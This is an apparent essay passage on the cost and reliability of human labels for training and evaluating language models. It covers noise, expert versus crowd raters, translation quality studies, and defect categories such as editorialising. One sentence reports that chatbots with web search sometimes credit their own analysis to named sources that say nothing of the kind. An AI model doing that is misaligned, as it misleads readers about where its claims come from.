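Wrong labels on different pairs partly cancel out in training, which favours labelling new pairs over relabelling old ones. However, Dorner and Hardt cite a 2008 study by Sheng and colleagues in which several labels per item beat new items for some decision-tree programs when the labels were very noisy. They also cite Chen and colleagues, who found the opposite in 2021 when training modern language models with realistic noise. In *Quantity vs Quality* (2022), Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller added controlled noise to a standard set of handwritten-digit images and found that relabelling old examples became more worthwhile as the noise grew. These results are consistent if second labels become more useful than new items above some noise level. That level is unknown for reward models trained on expert preferences, because none of these experiments tested them.

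Developers who already have several labels for a pair must also decide whether to merge them into one majority label. Suppose raters prefer A by two votes to one. The Bradley-Terry formula fits the three separate labels best when A's probability of being preferred is 2/3, which means a reward gap of 0.69. A merged label pushes the gap up without limit, as a vote of three to nil would. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, found the same effect in experiments on real data, where majority votes produced overconfident or otherwise miscalibrated predictions and keeping all the labels improved calibration. (A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% chance are right 70% of the time.) But in the analysis in *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022), merging generally gave better results once there were enough labellers per item.

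The choice of pairs may matter as much as the number of labels. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, had a language model write eight answers to each request and sent only one pair of them for labelling. Picking the pair with the closest rewards, as implied by the model itself, worked better than picking at random, and picking the pair with the widest gap worked worse. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps to 15,000 others made the trained model worse, so more labels didn't always help. But the labels came from a reward model rather than human raters, and a reward model gives a definite answer however close two texts are. Human experts may also find some of the pairs with the closest rewards hard to separate, and their labels would then be much noisier.

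Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study pairs that match the best of N answers with one of the others. They recommend a larger N when labels are scarce, because the best answer then tends to be clearly better and each comparison teaches more. The gap they describe is in real quality, while the gap in Yang and colleagues is in what the model currently predicts, so the two papers only seem to contradict each other. A pair can be clear to an expert when the model can't yet reliably predict the winner, and those are probably the best pairs to pay for. The theory also counts choosing the best of N as one query, but an expert who has to read eight legal briefs to find the best one would charge for more than one query.

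### When each label has to be right

Some uses of labels can't rely on errors averaging out across items. Examples are an answer key for screening new raters, a published test set whose users will look at individual items, and a test of a reward model's actual accuracy rather than just whether it beats another model. If the reward model is right on 90% of pairs and the labels on 75%, with independent errors, the measured accuracy is 70%. Labeling ten times as many pairs would make that estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 90%. Three raters per pair raise it to 77% and five to 82%, still well below the true 90%.

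An individual text scored by crowdworkers can need far more raters. Graham and colleagues concluded in a 2015 study, cited by Riley and colleagues, that a single translation needed at least 15 crowd ratings for its average score to track its true score well.

It costs less to bring in a third rater only when the first two differ, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues did. The final labels are as accurate as with three raters throughout, because a third rater can't change the majority when the first two agree. If raters are independent and right 75% of the time, the first two differ on 37.5% of pairs, so each pair needs 2.375 ratings on average instead of 3, or 21% fewer. With a panel of five, stopping as soon as one answer has three votes takes 3.8 ratings on average, or 25% fewer.

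Dorner and Hardt suggest that such a design might make multiple labels more competitive for comparing models, though they don't analyse it. By a rough calculation, single labels still do better, because taking 2.375 times as many single-labelled pairs cuts the random error by a factor of 1.54, more than the 1.375 gained from the vote.

More elaborate designs add raters to an item until the label's estimated reliability passes a threshold. In simulations with ten artificial labellers, *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) reports that this kind of rule yielded about 50% more labelled data on the same budget, and about 23% more when the labellers were less reliable. Artificial labellers make independent mistakes by design, which is the most favourable case.

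The first two real raters may agree on a wrong label, and their agreement ends the process. If their errors are independent, 10% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If the errors correlate at 0.4, 18% are wrong, and the third rater is called on less often because the first two differ on only 22.5% of pairs. Sending a random sample of the agreed pairs to a third person would at least reveal the problem.

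Under this rule, most of the money for third ratings also goes to pairs where they help little. In the earlier example, where half the pairs are easy and half are close, 84% of the third ratings go to the close pairs and raise accuracy there from 55% to 57%. The other 16% go to the easy pairs and raise accuracy from 95% to 99%. The rule therefore needs a limit on ratings per pair, after which the developer records a tie or asks somebody better qualified.

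Discarding every pair on which the first two raters differ saves ratings, but it makes every model look better than it is, because the pairs removed from the test set are mostly the close ones. With independent raters, the remaining pairs have labels that are 90% right and require 3.2 ratings per remaining pair, compared with five for a panel of five with the same accuracy.

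## When is an expert worth more than several non-experts?

If an expert charges $10 for a comparison and a crowdworker charges $2, a developer can spend $10 on either one expert label or five crowd labels. Which is the better buy depends on why the crowdworkers make mistakes. Extra labels average out random mistakes, such as those a rater makes after losing concentration or when guessing on a close pair. They don't correct systematic mistakes, which most raters make for the same reason, such as trusting a confident tone.

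### The exchange rate for random errors

Suppose careful judges would prefer one model's text to another's in 60% of pairs, a lead of 10 points over an even split. Raters who are right with probability p shrink that lead by a factor of 2p − 1, because each wrong label cancels a right one. Experts who are right 85% of the time would show a lead of 7 points, and non-experts who are right 65% of the time would show 3 points. To tell a lead from chance, a developer needs a number of labels that grows as the inverse square of the lead, so the value of one label is roughly proportional to

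(2p − 1)²

This is 0.49 for the expert and 0.09 for the non-expert, which makes one expert label worth about 5.4 non-expert labels.

In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) arrived at the same quantity while working on a different problem, how to get each item's label right as cheaply as possible. They average (2p − 1)² over the whole crowd to get q, then prove that the number of answers needed per item grows in proportion to 1/q. In one experiment, 28 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, judged which of two colours was closer to a third. Their q was about 0.175, the same as for a crowd in which everyone is right 71% of the time.

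The proof gives the number of answers needed only up to a constant factor, so it doesn't show that five or six non-experts can judge a single pair as well as one expert. Matching the expert by simple majority vote takes eleven non-experts.

| Non-expert accuracy | Non-expert labels worth one expert label when comparing models | Non-experts needed for a majority vote to match one expert (85%) |
|---|---|---|
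| 60% | 12.3 | 27 |
| 65% | 5.4 | 11 |
| 70% | 3.1 | 7 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 5 |

A few percentage points of crowdworker accuracy therefore determine which option is cheaper. At $2 a label, matching one $10 expert label costs about $11 if crowdworkers are right 65% of the time and about $6 if they are right 70% of the time. The cost of preparing items favors the expert. If each pair costs $4 to prepare and gets one label, an expert label costs $14 in all, while the 5.4 crowd labels needed at 65% accuracy, each on a different pair, cost about $33.

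A crowd's average accuracy can also be misleading. If 9% of a crowd are always right and everybody else tosses a coin, the average accuracy is only 54.5%, but q is 0.09, the same as for a crowd in which everyone is right 65% of the time. To benefit from the good minority, the developer has to weight the answers by estimated reliability, as Dawid and Skene's method does. Karger and colleagues show that with a plain majority vote, the number of answers needed can grow as 1/q² instead of 1/q. Finding the reliable 9% and giving them all the work would be better still. Karger and colleagues assume this is impossible because workers in an open market come and go, and they conclude that such markets need a good system for tracking workers' reputations. A developer with a standing panel, however, can test people and keep the best, which turns a crowd into something closer to a group of experts.

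### When more raters make the answer worse

The formula squares 2p − 1, so it assigns the same value to a rater who is right 45% of the time as to one who is right 55% of the time. But adding more 45% raters makes the majority vote less accurate. A majority of three is right 42.5% of the time (0.45³ + 3 × 0.45² × 0.55), and a majority of eleven 37%. Karger and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that workers are right more than half the time on average.

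Most crowds would be right about most pairs, but many could be wrong about one kind, such as pairs where the worse text sounds more confident. Suppose these make up a quarter of all pairs, and raters are right about them 35% of the time and about the rest 75% of the time. Their average accuracy is 65%, as in the earlier example, but a majority vote of eleven raters is right only 76% of the time instead of 85%. No panel gets above 77%, and a very large one gets about 75%, because its majority is right about nearly all the ordinary pairs and wrong about nearly all the others. In this case, an expert who is right 85% of the time is worth more than any number of non-experts.

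Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with labels they had made themselves on 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, especially in assertive texts. In cautious texts, crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in texts written without either instruction, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers' labels aren't a perfect standard, since they knew what they were testing for.

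Careless raters can also push results in one direction. Even pure guessing can do this, because it pulls every average towards the middle of the scale. In *Position*, which argues that many labels don't reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two existing sets of human feedback. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Many of these questions have no known right answer, so the changes show how much the results depend on the choice of raters, but not which set of raters was better.

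Developers can look for systematic error without an answer key by measuring how often raters agree. If the two possible answers are equally common and raters err independently, kappa between two raters from the same pool equals (2p − 1)², so a small pilot in each pool gives an estimate of the exchange rate. Raters who make the same mistakes also agree with each other, which inflates kappa and distorts the estimate. The developer should therefore also have an expert label some of the same items. In the example with purely random errors, two non-experts agree on 54.5% of items, and a non-expert agrees with the expert on 60.5%. In the example with the confident texts, both figures are 60.5%. If non-experts agree with each other as much as they agree with the expert, they may share a bias that the expert doesn't have.

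*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) found the reassuring pattern. Six screened crowdworkers labelled German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not, and a specialist relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing their answers. The specialist matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of these comments and had an average kappa of 0.65 with individual crowdworkers, compared with 0.47 between the crowdworkers themselves. If the formula held exactly, an expert label would be worth about two crowd labels on this task. It holds only roughly, since most comments weren't hostile, and the result rests on one expert. The comments also required no specialist knowledge beyond German and some familiarity with German politics.

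### Translators and crowdworkers on the same scale

The founding experiment on this question came from machine translation, because the field had long relied on cheap ratings and had begun to claim that machines translated as well as people. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-rated ten sets of translations in each of two language pairs from a 2020 competition. Human translators had produced three of the ten English-to-German sets and two of the ten Chinese-to-English sets. Crowdworkers scored every segment (usually a sentence) from 0 to 6, as did six professional translators for each language pair. A separate group of six professionals marked errors under MQM instead.

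The crowdworkers and the first group of professionals used the same scale, so their results differ mainly because of expertise. The results of the two professional groups differ mainly because the groups used different methods.

| Translation | Rank from crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | Rank from professionals, 0–6 scale | Rank from other professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
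| English to German, Human A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English to German, Human P | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese to English, Human A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese to English, Human B | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese to English, THUNLP (machine) | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Both groups of professionals rated every human translation above every machine translation, but in Chinese to English, crowdworkers rated five machine systems above one of the human translations, Human B. For German, crowdworkers scored the best human translation 0.20 points above the best machine translation, while professionals using the same scale scored it 1.21 points above.

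Professionals could see that Human P was a correct translation, but crowdworkers missed this. Linguists had produced Human P by rewording an existing translation as much as they could, with synonyms and different sentence structures. Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. That preference would make their errors systematic.

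Crowdworkers gave one rating per segment and professionals gave three, but this difference probably matters little. Each crowd average for German rests on about 1,400 ratings, so if individual scores vary by about one point, chance would typically separate two equally good systems by about 0.04. Crowdworkers put Human P 0.07 points below the best machine system, and professionals put it 0.37 points above. Two more crowd ratings per segment would have reduced the random error but could hardly have closed the gap between these two results. The random error would be larger than this estimate, though, if harsh and lenient crowdworkers were spread unevenly over the systems.

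Changing the method affected the ranks much less. For German, the two groups of professionals disagreed only about the order of two neighbouring machine systems, but their scores on individual segments correlated at only about 0.5.

### Two pools of raters, one ranking

Most people can't translate, so results from translation may overstate what experts add when judging ordinary language-model output. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined two public collections of preference labels for such output. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Each was judged by two crowdworkers and two experts, and the paper says the experts were screened for subject knowledge. MT-Bench also covers six models and has 292 comparisons that both the benchmark's creators and recruited experts judged, so it compares two kinds of informed rater rather than experts with a crowd.

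With only two raters per pool, a disagreement leaves no majority. The two MultiPref experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so any analysis of the whole collection depends heavily on how the analyst breaks ties. Jha avoided the problem by keeping only items on which both pools were unanimous.

| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pools compared | Experts and crowdworkers | Creators and recruited experts |
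| Comparisons with both pools unanimous | 2,885 | 246 |
| Pools gave different labels | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Pools chose opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Models that changed rank | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Most of the differing labels came from one pool calling a tie and the other naming a winner. Across all of MultiPref, the share of cases where the pools named opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for ties. Four of the five rules Jha tried left the ranking unchanged. The other changed the positions of four models, which Jha attributes to how that rule interacts with a surplus of wins for the second answer in each pair.

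Chance could produce a figure as large as 9.2%, so it shouldn't be read as the share of items on which experts know better. If every rater in both pools picked the better text 80% of the time, erred independently and never called a tie, two unanimous pairs of raters would still choose opposite winners on 11% of items. MT-Bench, which used no crowdworkers, gave nearly the same figure as MultiPref. The reversals are still a problem for anyone who trains a reward model on individual labels, but they don't show that crowdworkers and experts want different things.

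The models' win rates are better evidence of a difference between the pools. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Random error in samples of this size would produce shifts of about one point, so the pools probably do differ somewhat. The difference wasn't large enough to reorder these six models, whose win rates were mostly well separated. The closest two were 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates a 38% chance that they would swap. When Jha repeatedly resampled the items at random, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the samples.

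Switching pools is more likely to change the order of a longer ranking, because the gaps between neighbours are smaller. Jha estimates the probability of at least one change at 0.86 for ten models and 0.9997 for twenty, if the models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates. The estimate assumes independent, normally distributed shifts, and only six models were available to check it. One changed place in a list of twenty may not matter much to a user. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who promises to release the code once the paper is accepted, so the result needs checking by others. The paper also reports that three LLM judges agreed slightly more with crowdworkers than with experts.

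The translation results don't contradict these rankings. Crowdworkers scored all ten Chinese-to-English systems within 0.28 points of one another, so even a small bias could reorder them. In the MultiPref ranking, one gap between neighbouring models was 11.1 percentage points, which a shift of 2 or 3 points couldn't close. If a developer only wants to know which of two very different models people prefer, expert labels are probably a waste of money.

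### Profession, training or practice?

So far, "expert" has meant a translator, a hate-speech specialist, a benchmark's creator, or someone who passed a screening. Somebody had a reason to trust each of these people, but they have little else in common.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked raters to decide whether a person or a language model had written an article, a task that has right answers. Four people who never used language models, or didn't use them for writing, identified 56.7% of the machine-written articles and mislabeled about half of the human-written ones. They did hardly better than chance, but rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five people who often used language models for writing and editing identified 92.7% of the machine-written articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human-written ones. The majority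 vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

Working as a writer wasn't enough. The four who failed included a writer with an advanced degree and a copywriter who also taught English. Another used language models every day but worked in finance and operations. Even people with both kinds of experience needed testing. After one rater did very well in a pilot, the researchers recruited ten more who had professional experience in writing or editing and often used language models. Five passed a short test of hard examples, and four of those then got at least 90% right on a full set of 60 articles and joined the panel. The study therefore can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of selection. Its results on the four later sets of articles are more reliable, because the researchers had used the first set to choose the panel.

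The four unsuccessful raters also shared false beliefs. They took unusual words as a sign of machine writing, and often attributed text in a neutral tone to a machine. Someone who makes the second mistake would be a poor judge of encyclopaedia articles, which are supposed to be neutral.

Experts can also rely on cues that stop working. One of the five treated slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, which worked until the researchers introduced a newer model that wrote more informally. The rater's detection rate fell to 16.7%, and then to zero when the researchers also told the model how to avoid detection. The panel still reached the right verdict on nearly every article, because the others looked for different things, such as unnatural quotations or a poor flow of ideas. Husain recommends relying on one expert, but if that rater had been the only one, nobody would have noticed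 the failure without an answer key.

This kind of expertise was also cheap, since both experts and non-experts received $2 an article, plus bonuses. The developer's extra cost came from testing candidates and rejecting most of them.

Better instructions and a better form can narrow the gap by improving non-experts' labels. When Hakimi and colleagues asked raters a single question about hostility to immigrants, chance-corrected agreement was only 0.175. They then split the question in two, asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed them negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49. They also screened their raters, so the new form may not account for the whole increase.

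Experts' written criteria may leave out much of what they weigh, which would make it harder for a developer to pay for the criteria once and have cheaper raters apply them. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had three language-technology researchers and six IT professionals score business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The team then adjusted a language model to imitate each expert's scores. When they added the expert's stated criteria to a description of the expert's background, the model matched the scores less often for seven of the nine experts. However, the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so they may also have been justifying their scores in hindsight, and a larger model might have made better use of the criteria.

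The same experts rescored some proposals about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The paper doesn't report counts, but all its percentages are multiples of 12.5%, so the sample may have been tiny. Still, experts whose standards drift add random error, as other raters do, so a single label from one of them is less trustworthy than a buyer might expect from the fee.

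### Are ordinary readers the right judges?

All these comparisons assume that the expert is closer to the truth. Somebody building a product for the public could reply that ordinary readers are the right judges, and that a translator who admires a free rendering is judging for other translators. Karger and colleagues mention a definition that fits this view, in which the right answer is whatever most of the crowd would say. Under that definition, crowdworkers are necessarily right more than half the time, and experts can be systematically wrong. For example, a bridge engineer might prefer a paragraph full of load figures that most readers would skip. If each engineer agreed with readers on only 45% of pairs, the majority vote of three engineers would match readers on 42.5%.

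The reply works for questions of taste, such as whether a text is clear, pleasant or too long, but it has two weaknesses. First, crowdworkers aren't the product's readers. They judge quickly, for pay, text they had no reason to want, so a developer who cares about readers' opinions should recruit actual users. Second, readers also want things they can't check for themselves. Someone who prefers a confident answer will usually stop preferring it after learning that it is false, so a preference formed without knowing about the error is a poor guide to what that reader wants.

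Developers can ask each group about what it can judge. Readers can say whether the paragraph about the footbridge is easy to follow, and an engineer or an editor can say whether the cost is correct and whether the criticism has a source. Sometimes the answers will conflict. Many readers may enjoy "a shameful waste of public money" even after an editor has told them it is opinion. Developers then have to decide whether they are making an encyclopaedia or something livelier, and more labels from either group won't settle that.

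## What counts as a defect, and do raters agree on it?

A developer who decides to make an encyclopaedia can use that goal to list the faults raters should mark. Translation researchers have long marked faults this way, and their scheme shows what a label needs to contain.

### The parts of a label

In the version of MQM that Freitag and colleagues used, a professional translator reads each translated segment beside the original, highlights the words at fault, and gives each error a category and a severity. The categories come from a fixed list with headings such as accuracy, fluency, terminology and style, and more specific types under them (accuracy includes mistranslation and omission). An error is major if it could mislead a reader, and minor if a reader would notice it but still get the right meaning. The translator can also mark wording as neutral, meaning they would have translated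 it differently but don't count it as an error.

Translators mark at most five errors per segment. If they find more, they mark the five worst. If a segment is too garbled to separate into errors, they give the whole segment a single label. The limit saves time, but a segment with six errors and one with twelve are both recorded as having five.

Spans work badly for marking omissions. Text B in the footbridge example doesn't mention the £2.9 million budget, which a reader needs to judge the cost, but there are no words to highlight. A translator can highlight the missing words in the original, but an encyclopaedia paragraph has no original, so the team needs a separate way to record omissions.

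### Editorialising and vague attribution

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have had to describe both faults in the footbridge example because people keep pasting chatbot text into articles. Their advice page, Signs of AI writing, collects typical wording with real examples.

Editorialising includes the writer's interpretations as well as opinions. The blog post *LLM writing is shallow and superficial* (2025) quotes the section on editorialising from the 2025 version of the Wikipedia page. According to that section, language models often add their own analysis and opinions even when a user asks for neutral text. Its words to watch included "it's important to note", "it is worth" and "no discussion would be complete without".

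By October 2026 the page also covered closely related habits in detail. Models inflate a subject's importance with phrases such as "is a testament" and "key turning point", and they attach shallow analysis to the ends of sentences, often beginning with "highlighting" or "reflecting". One article described the founding of a Catalan statistics office as "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". A similar article about a footbridge might read "It opened in 1998, marking a pivotal moment for the town". The closing clause is as much an opinion as "a shameful waste of public money", but a rater could easily miss it because it is polite and sounds formal.

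Wikipedia's editors list "Industry reports", "Observers have cited", "Experts argue" and "Some critics argue" among the words to watch for vague attribution. They put overgeneralisation under the same heading, for example when a text refers to several publications but cites only one or two. One of their examples names two toy-industry publications and cites both, but it puts "such as" before the names, which implies that other publications agreed.

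Raters need to separate these two faults from their neighbours.

| Wording in a footbridge article | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "a shameful waste of public money" | Editorialising | The writer's own verdict |
| "a breathtaking bridge with unrivalled views" | Promotional wording | Praise that would suit an advertisement |
| "Critics say the council ignored warnings" | Vague attribution | Nobody can tell who the critics are |
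| "The council received four warnings", with no source | Unsupported claim | A statement of fact that readers can't check |
| "Critics blamed the council", followed by three named critics and what each wrote | None | A fair summary of what follows |

Promotional wording also expresses the writer's opinion, so it fits the definition of editorialising. The guidelines have to state which label takes priority, or two raters who see the same fault will record it differently. An unsupported claim may well be true, and it doesn't cite a made-up source.

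Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing warns that chatbots with web search may attribute their own analysis to a named source that contains nothing like it. This is worse than a vague attribution such as "Critics say", but harder to notice, and a rater who only reads the article will miss it. If raters mark vague attributions without checking the named sources, a model trained on their labels could learn to add names instead of finding sources.

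A match with the word lists is also only a reason to look at a sentence more closely. The editors who maintain the page describe its contents as signs of possible problems and point out that people write this way too. A rater who marks every "Experts argue" will wrongly flag sentences that go on to name the experts.

### Three lists of faults in prose

Other teams have built broader lists, and their choices reflect the texts they started from. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) asked 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs by three language models. Their LAMP corpus has 8,035 edits, or 7.6 per paragraph, in seven categories: cliché, unnecessary exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tense. About three-quarters of the paragraphs are literary fiction, and the rest are travel writing,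 food writing and personal essays. The list has no category for vague attribution, because short stories don't cite sources and their narrators are free to give opinions.

Every LAMP label comes with a rewrite, which shows what the writer objected to more precisely than a category name can. However, writers also change wording to suit their taste, so an edit isn't always evidence of a fault. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the writers agreed on which language-model habits were undesirable. Agreeing on that is easier than agreeing on whether a particular sentence has one of those habits.

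"Slop" is a popular word for poor text that seems to come from a language model. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people who worked in writing, journalism, linguistics, language technology or philosophy to define the term, then sorted the answers into categories. Five professional copy-editors tested the categories in a calibration round on ten news articles and ten short answers to search queries, and the researchers then revised them.

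The final list has seven categories: density, relevance, factuality, bias, structure, coherence and tone. Bias covers both unneeded opinion and the absence of a point of view that the text needs. An earlier list included vagueness, which the researchers merged into density. A rater who noticed "Critics say" would therefore have to choose among several categories, none of which quite fits.

Wikipedia editors can put a banner on any page they think contains AI-generated text, and can add a reason in their own words rather than choosing from a researcher's list. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected all 11,882 of these banners from October 2024 to September 2026, of which 6,046 gave a reason. Three coders labelled the reasons independently and discussed the ambiguous ones, using 467 different labels, 212 of them only once. The researchers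 then grouped the labels into features of the text, its content, its author, "vibes" and references to outside resources such as detection software. The reasons included "editorializing tone", "undue emphasis on significance", "promotional tone" and "random adjectives that feel opinionated".

| List | Where the categories came from | Texts | Who marked them | Closest match to editorialising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
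| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Professional editing practice | 1,057 paragraphs, mostly fiction | 18 professional writers | Unnecessary exposition, loosely |
| Shaib and colleagues | Definitions from 19 experts | News articles and short answers | Five copy-editors, then three of them | Bias |
| Morgenstern and colleagues | Editors' own reasons | 11,780 Wikipedia pages | 797 Wikipedia editors | Editorialising, undue emphasis |

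The Wikipedia tags show what bothers people who maintain an encyclopaedia, but they are weak evidence about how well editors agree. Nearly every page has only one tag, so there is usually no second judgement to compare it with. Three editors placed about 70% of all the tags. Editors also learn from each other, because the signs they report go into the advice page and later editors take wording from it. Two editors who both write "editorializing tone" may have got the phrase there. The editors were trying to spot machine-written text, and bad human writing can have the same faults.

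### What three copy-editors agreed on

Shaib and colleagues measured agreement at several levels. They kept three of the five copy-editors, who each marked 71 news articles and 41 short answers, including 45 articles and ten answers that all three marked.

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Which passages have a fault? | 64% to 80% of marked spans overlap another rater's |
| Which categories occur in the text? | 0.37 to 0.44, corrected for chance, with credit for partial matches |
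| Does the text contain bias? | Kappa 0.15, AC1 0.73 |
| Is the text slop overall? | Kappa −0.12 to 0.11, AC1 0.07 to 0.21 |

AC1 is an alternative to Cohen's kappa in which chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of texts that raters mark as having a fault. This is small when the fault is rare. For the earlier pair of raters, who each find editorialising in 10% of texts and agree on 90%, kappa is 0.44 but AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

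The researchers consider AC1 more reliable here because the raters used the categories at different rates, and they count a category as dependable if its AC1 is above 0.5. Bias is well above that threshold. But kappa and AC1 together imply that each rater marked bias in about 14% of the texts and that any two raters agreed on about 80%. When one rater marked bias, another did so only about 27% of the time. The high AC1 comes mostly from texts where neither rater marked bias, which doesn't help a developer who wants to find the biased ones.

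The raters gave their overall verdicts before marking any faults. On average they called 36% of the texts slop, and the agreement figures imply that any two raters agreed on roughly 50% to 57% of the texts. If they had assigned the same share of slop verdicts at random, they would have agreed on 54%. The researchers attribute the low kappa to slop being uncommon, but 36% isn't especially rare, and AC1 is also low. The researchers also expected personal taste to affect the overall verdicts. Agreement was higher on the news articles alone.

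So the copy-editors often marked the same passages, but they agreed less on what the faults were and hardly at all on whether a text was bad overall. Part of this contrast comes from how agreement was measured. The span measure counts any overlap as a match and doesn't correct for chance, so a rater who highlights long passages will match almost everybody.

### Why careful raters differ

Suppose two careful raters, Dora and Emil, label Text B.

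| Span in Text B | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| "a shameful waste of public money" | Editorialising, major | Editorialising, major |
| "Critics say" | Vague attribution, minor | Vague attribution, minor |
| "ignored repeated warnings" | No label | Editorialising, major |

Dora reasons that "ignored" is the critics' word, so the only fault is that the critics are unnamed. Emil reasons that because no critics are named, the accusation is the writer's own. Both readings are sensible, and a third rater would only produce a two-to-one vote. A guideline could settle it: "If a claim is credited to unnamed people, mark the whole sentence once, as vague attribution. Make it major if the claim accuses somebody of wrongdoing." Dora and Emil would then both mark the second sentence of Text B as a major vague attribution. The rule doesn't apply to Text A, because its explanation for the overrun comes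 from a named report.

Dora and Emil disagreed about a category. The copy-editors had similar trouble in their trial round, when some took "fluency" to mean natural wording and others took it to mean correct grammar. Even raters who understand the terms can disagree when categories overlap. "Marking a pivotal moment for the town" is editorialising, inflated importance and perhaps promotion. It makes sense to merge two categories if raters regularly confuse them and the developer would deal with both in the same way. But merging vague attribution into a category as broad as density would hide the fault the developer wanted to count.

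Raters who find the same fault can appear to disagree because they highlight different spans. Suppose Dora highlights "Critics say" and Emil highlights the whole ten-word sentence for the same fault. Their agreement is 0% if spans must match exactly, 20% if it is measured as the share of highlighted words they have in common, and 100% if any overlap counts. Asking raters to mark whole sentences avoids this problem but doesn't show how many separate faults a sentence contains.

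Raters also have different thresholds for marking a fault. The copy-editors disagreed over whether to mark every fault or only the most noticeable ones. In translation campaigns that used MQM, one panel marked an average of 3.37 errors per segment and another marked 0.53. If errors occurred at random at those rates, about 3% of segments would have no marks in the first campaign, compared with 59% in the second. A panel averaging 3.37 would also often reach the limit of five. Some of the gap may come from the translations, since harder texts or longer segments produce more errors. To measure how much, both panels would have to mark some of the same texts. Until they do, a developer can't conclude that a model averaging 0.53 errors per segment with one panel writes better than a model averaging 3.37 with the other.

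Finally, raters miss defects. Suppose a set of articles contains 50 vague attributions, and Dora and Emil each notice 60% of them, independently. Each marks 30, but they share only 18. Two-fifths of each rater's marks therefore have no match, even though the two would agree about all 50 if somebody pointed them out.

A team can estimate the total number of faults by multiplying the two raters' counts and dividing by the number of faults both found, which gives 30 × 30 / 18 = 50. Dora and Emil found 42 between them, so they missed about eight. The estimate will usually be too low, because both raters tend to notice the same obvious faults.

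Voting is a poor way to combine labels when the main problem is missed faults. If three raters each notice 60% of the faults, a majority vote keeps 65% of them, whereas keeping every mark preserves 94%. But keeping every mark also lets in those of a rater with a very low threshold for calling something a fault. A better procedure is to collect all the marks, then show each one made by only one rater to another rater and ask whether it is correct. People are better at recognising a fault that somebody has pointed out than at finding it unaided.

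### One standard or each rater's own?

Low agreement is a problem to fix when the guidelines set one standard for every rater, such as "Mark any evaluative wording that the text doesn't credit to a named source." If raters are instead told to "Mark anything that sounds biased to you," they give their own views, and their disagreement shows how readers differ.

An open invitation can produce opposite labels from different groups. Morgenstern and colleagues also surveyed 74 high-school and university students in Vermont, and many of them associated AI writing with a neutral tone and a lack of opinions. One complained that it "doesn't seem like a person who cares about the issue". Wikipedia editors instead flagged text that was "too enthusiastic" or promotional. The question was what made text seem machine-written, not what made it bad, but the students were plainly not praising neutrality.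 Some of them might find Text A lifeless and prefer Text B for having an opinion, so guidelines for an encyclopaedia have to rule out opinion as a reason to prefer a text.

Raters can also give both a personal verdict and a list of defined faults, as long as the two stay separate. Shaib and colleagues asked for a verdict on each text and then for faults from a defined list, so the poor agreement on the verdicts isn't a reason to discard the marked spans. MQM's neutral severity makes a similar separation within a single label. A rater who dislikes the word "overrun" in Text A can mark it as neutral, which records the objection without counting it as an error. If several raters mark the same wording as neutral, the team should decide whether the guidelines need a rule about it.

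## What does labelling defects cost?

Most parts of defect labelling take expert time, including settling disputes like Dora and Emil's. Before labelling starts, somebody has to draw up the categories, write guidelines with examples and revise both after a calibration round, and every rater has to learn them.

The rest of the cost is per text. Raters have to read both drafts whether they are comparing them or labelling their faults. Labelling adds the time to mark each span and choose its category and severity, so a clean text like Text A takes little longer to label than to compare, while a bad one can take several times as long. Adjudication also takes longer with more faults, because a second rater can dispute each mark.

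Kunilovskaya and colleagues' hand-coding of papers gives an idea of what double reading and adjudication cost, though it didn't involve defects. They put the staff cost at about €6,300 for 72 tasks, or about €88 a task. Each task had 26 entries, so a final entry cost about €3.40. The total fits roughly 160 hours at €39 an hour, if the hours they list are totals for each grade of staff. Part of the money probably went on reading that produced no labels, because they dropped 20 of the 61 papers they started with, some of them only after a third person had failed to settle how many tasks the paper contained.

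People who can apply a long list of categories are also scarce, which raises their hourly rate. Translation researchers have measured how much dropping the categories saves.

### The ESA experiment

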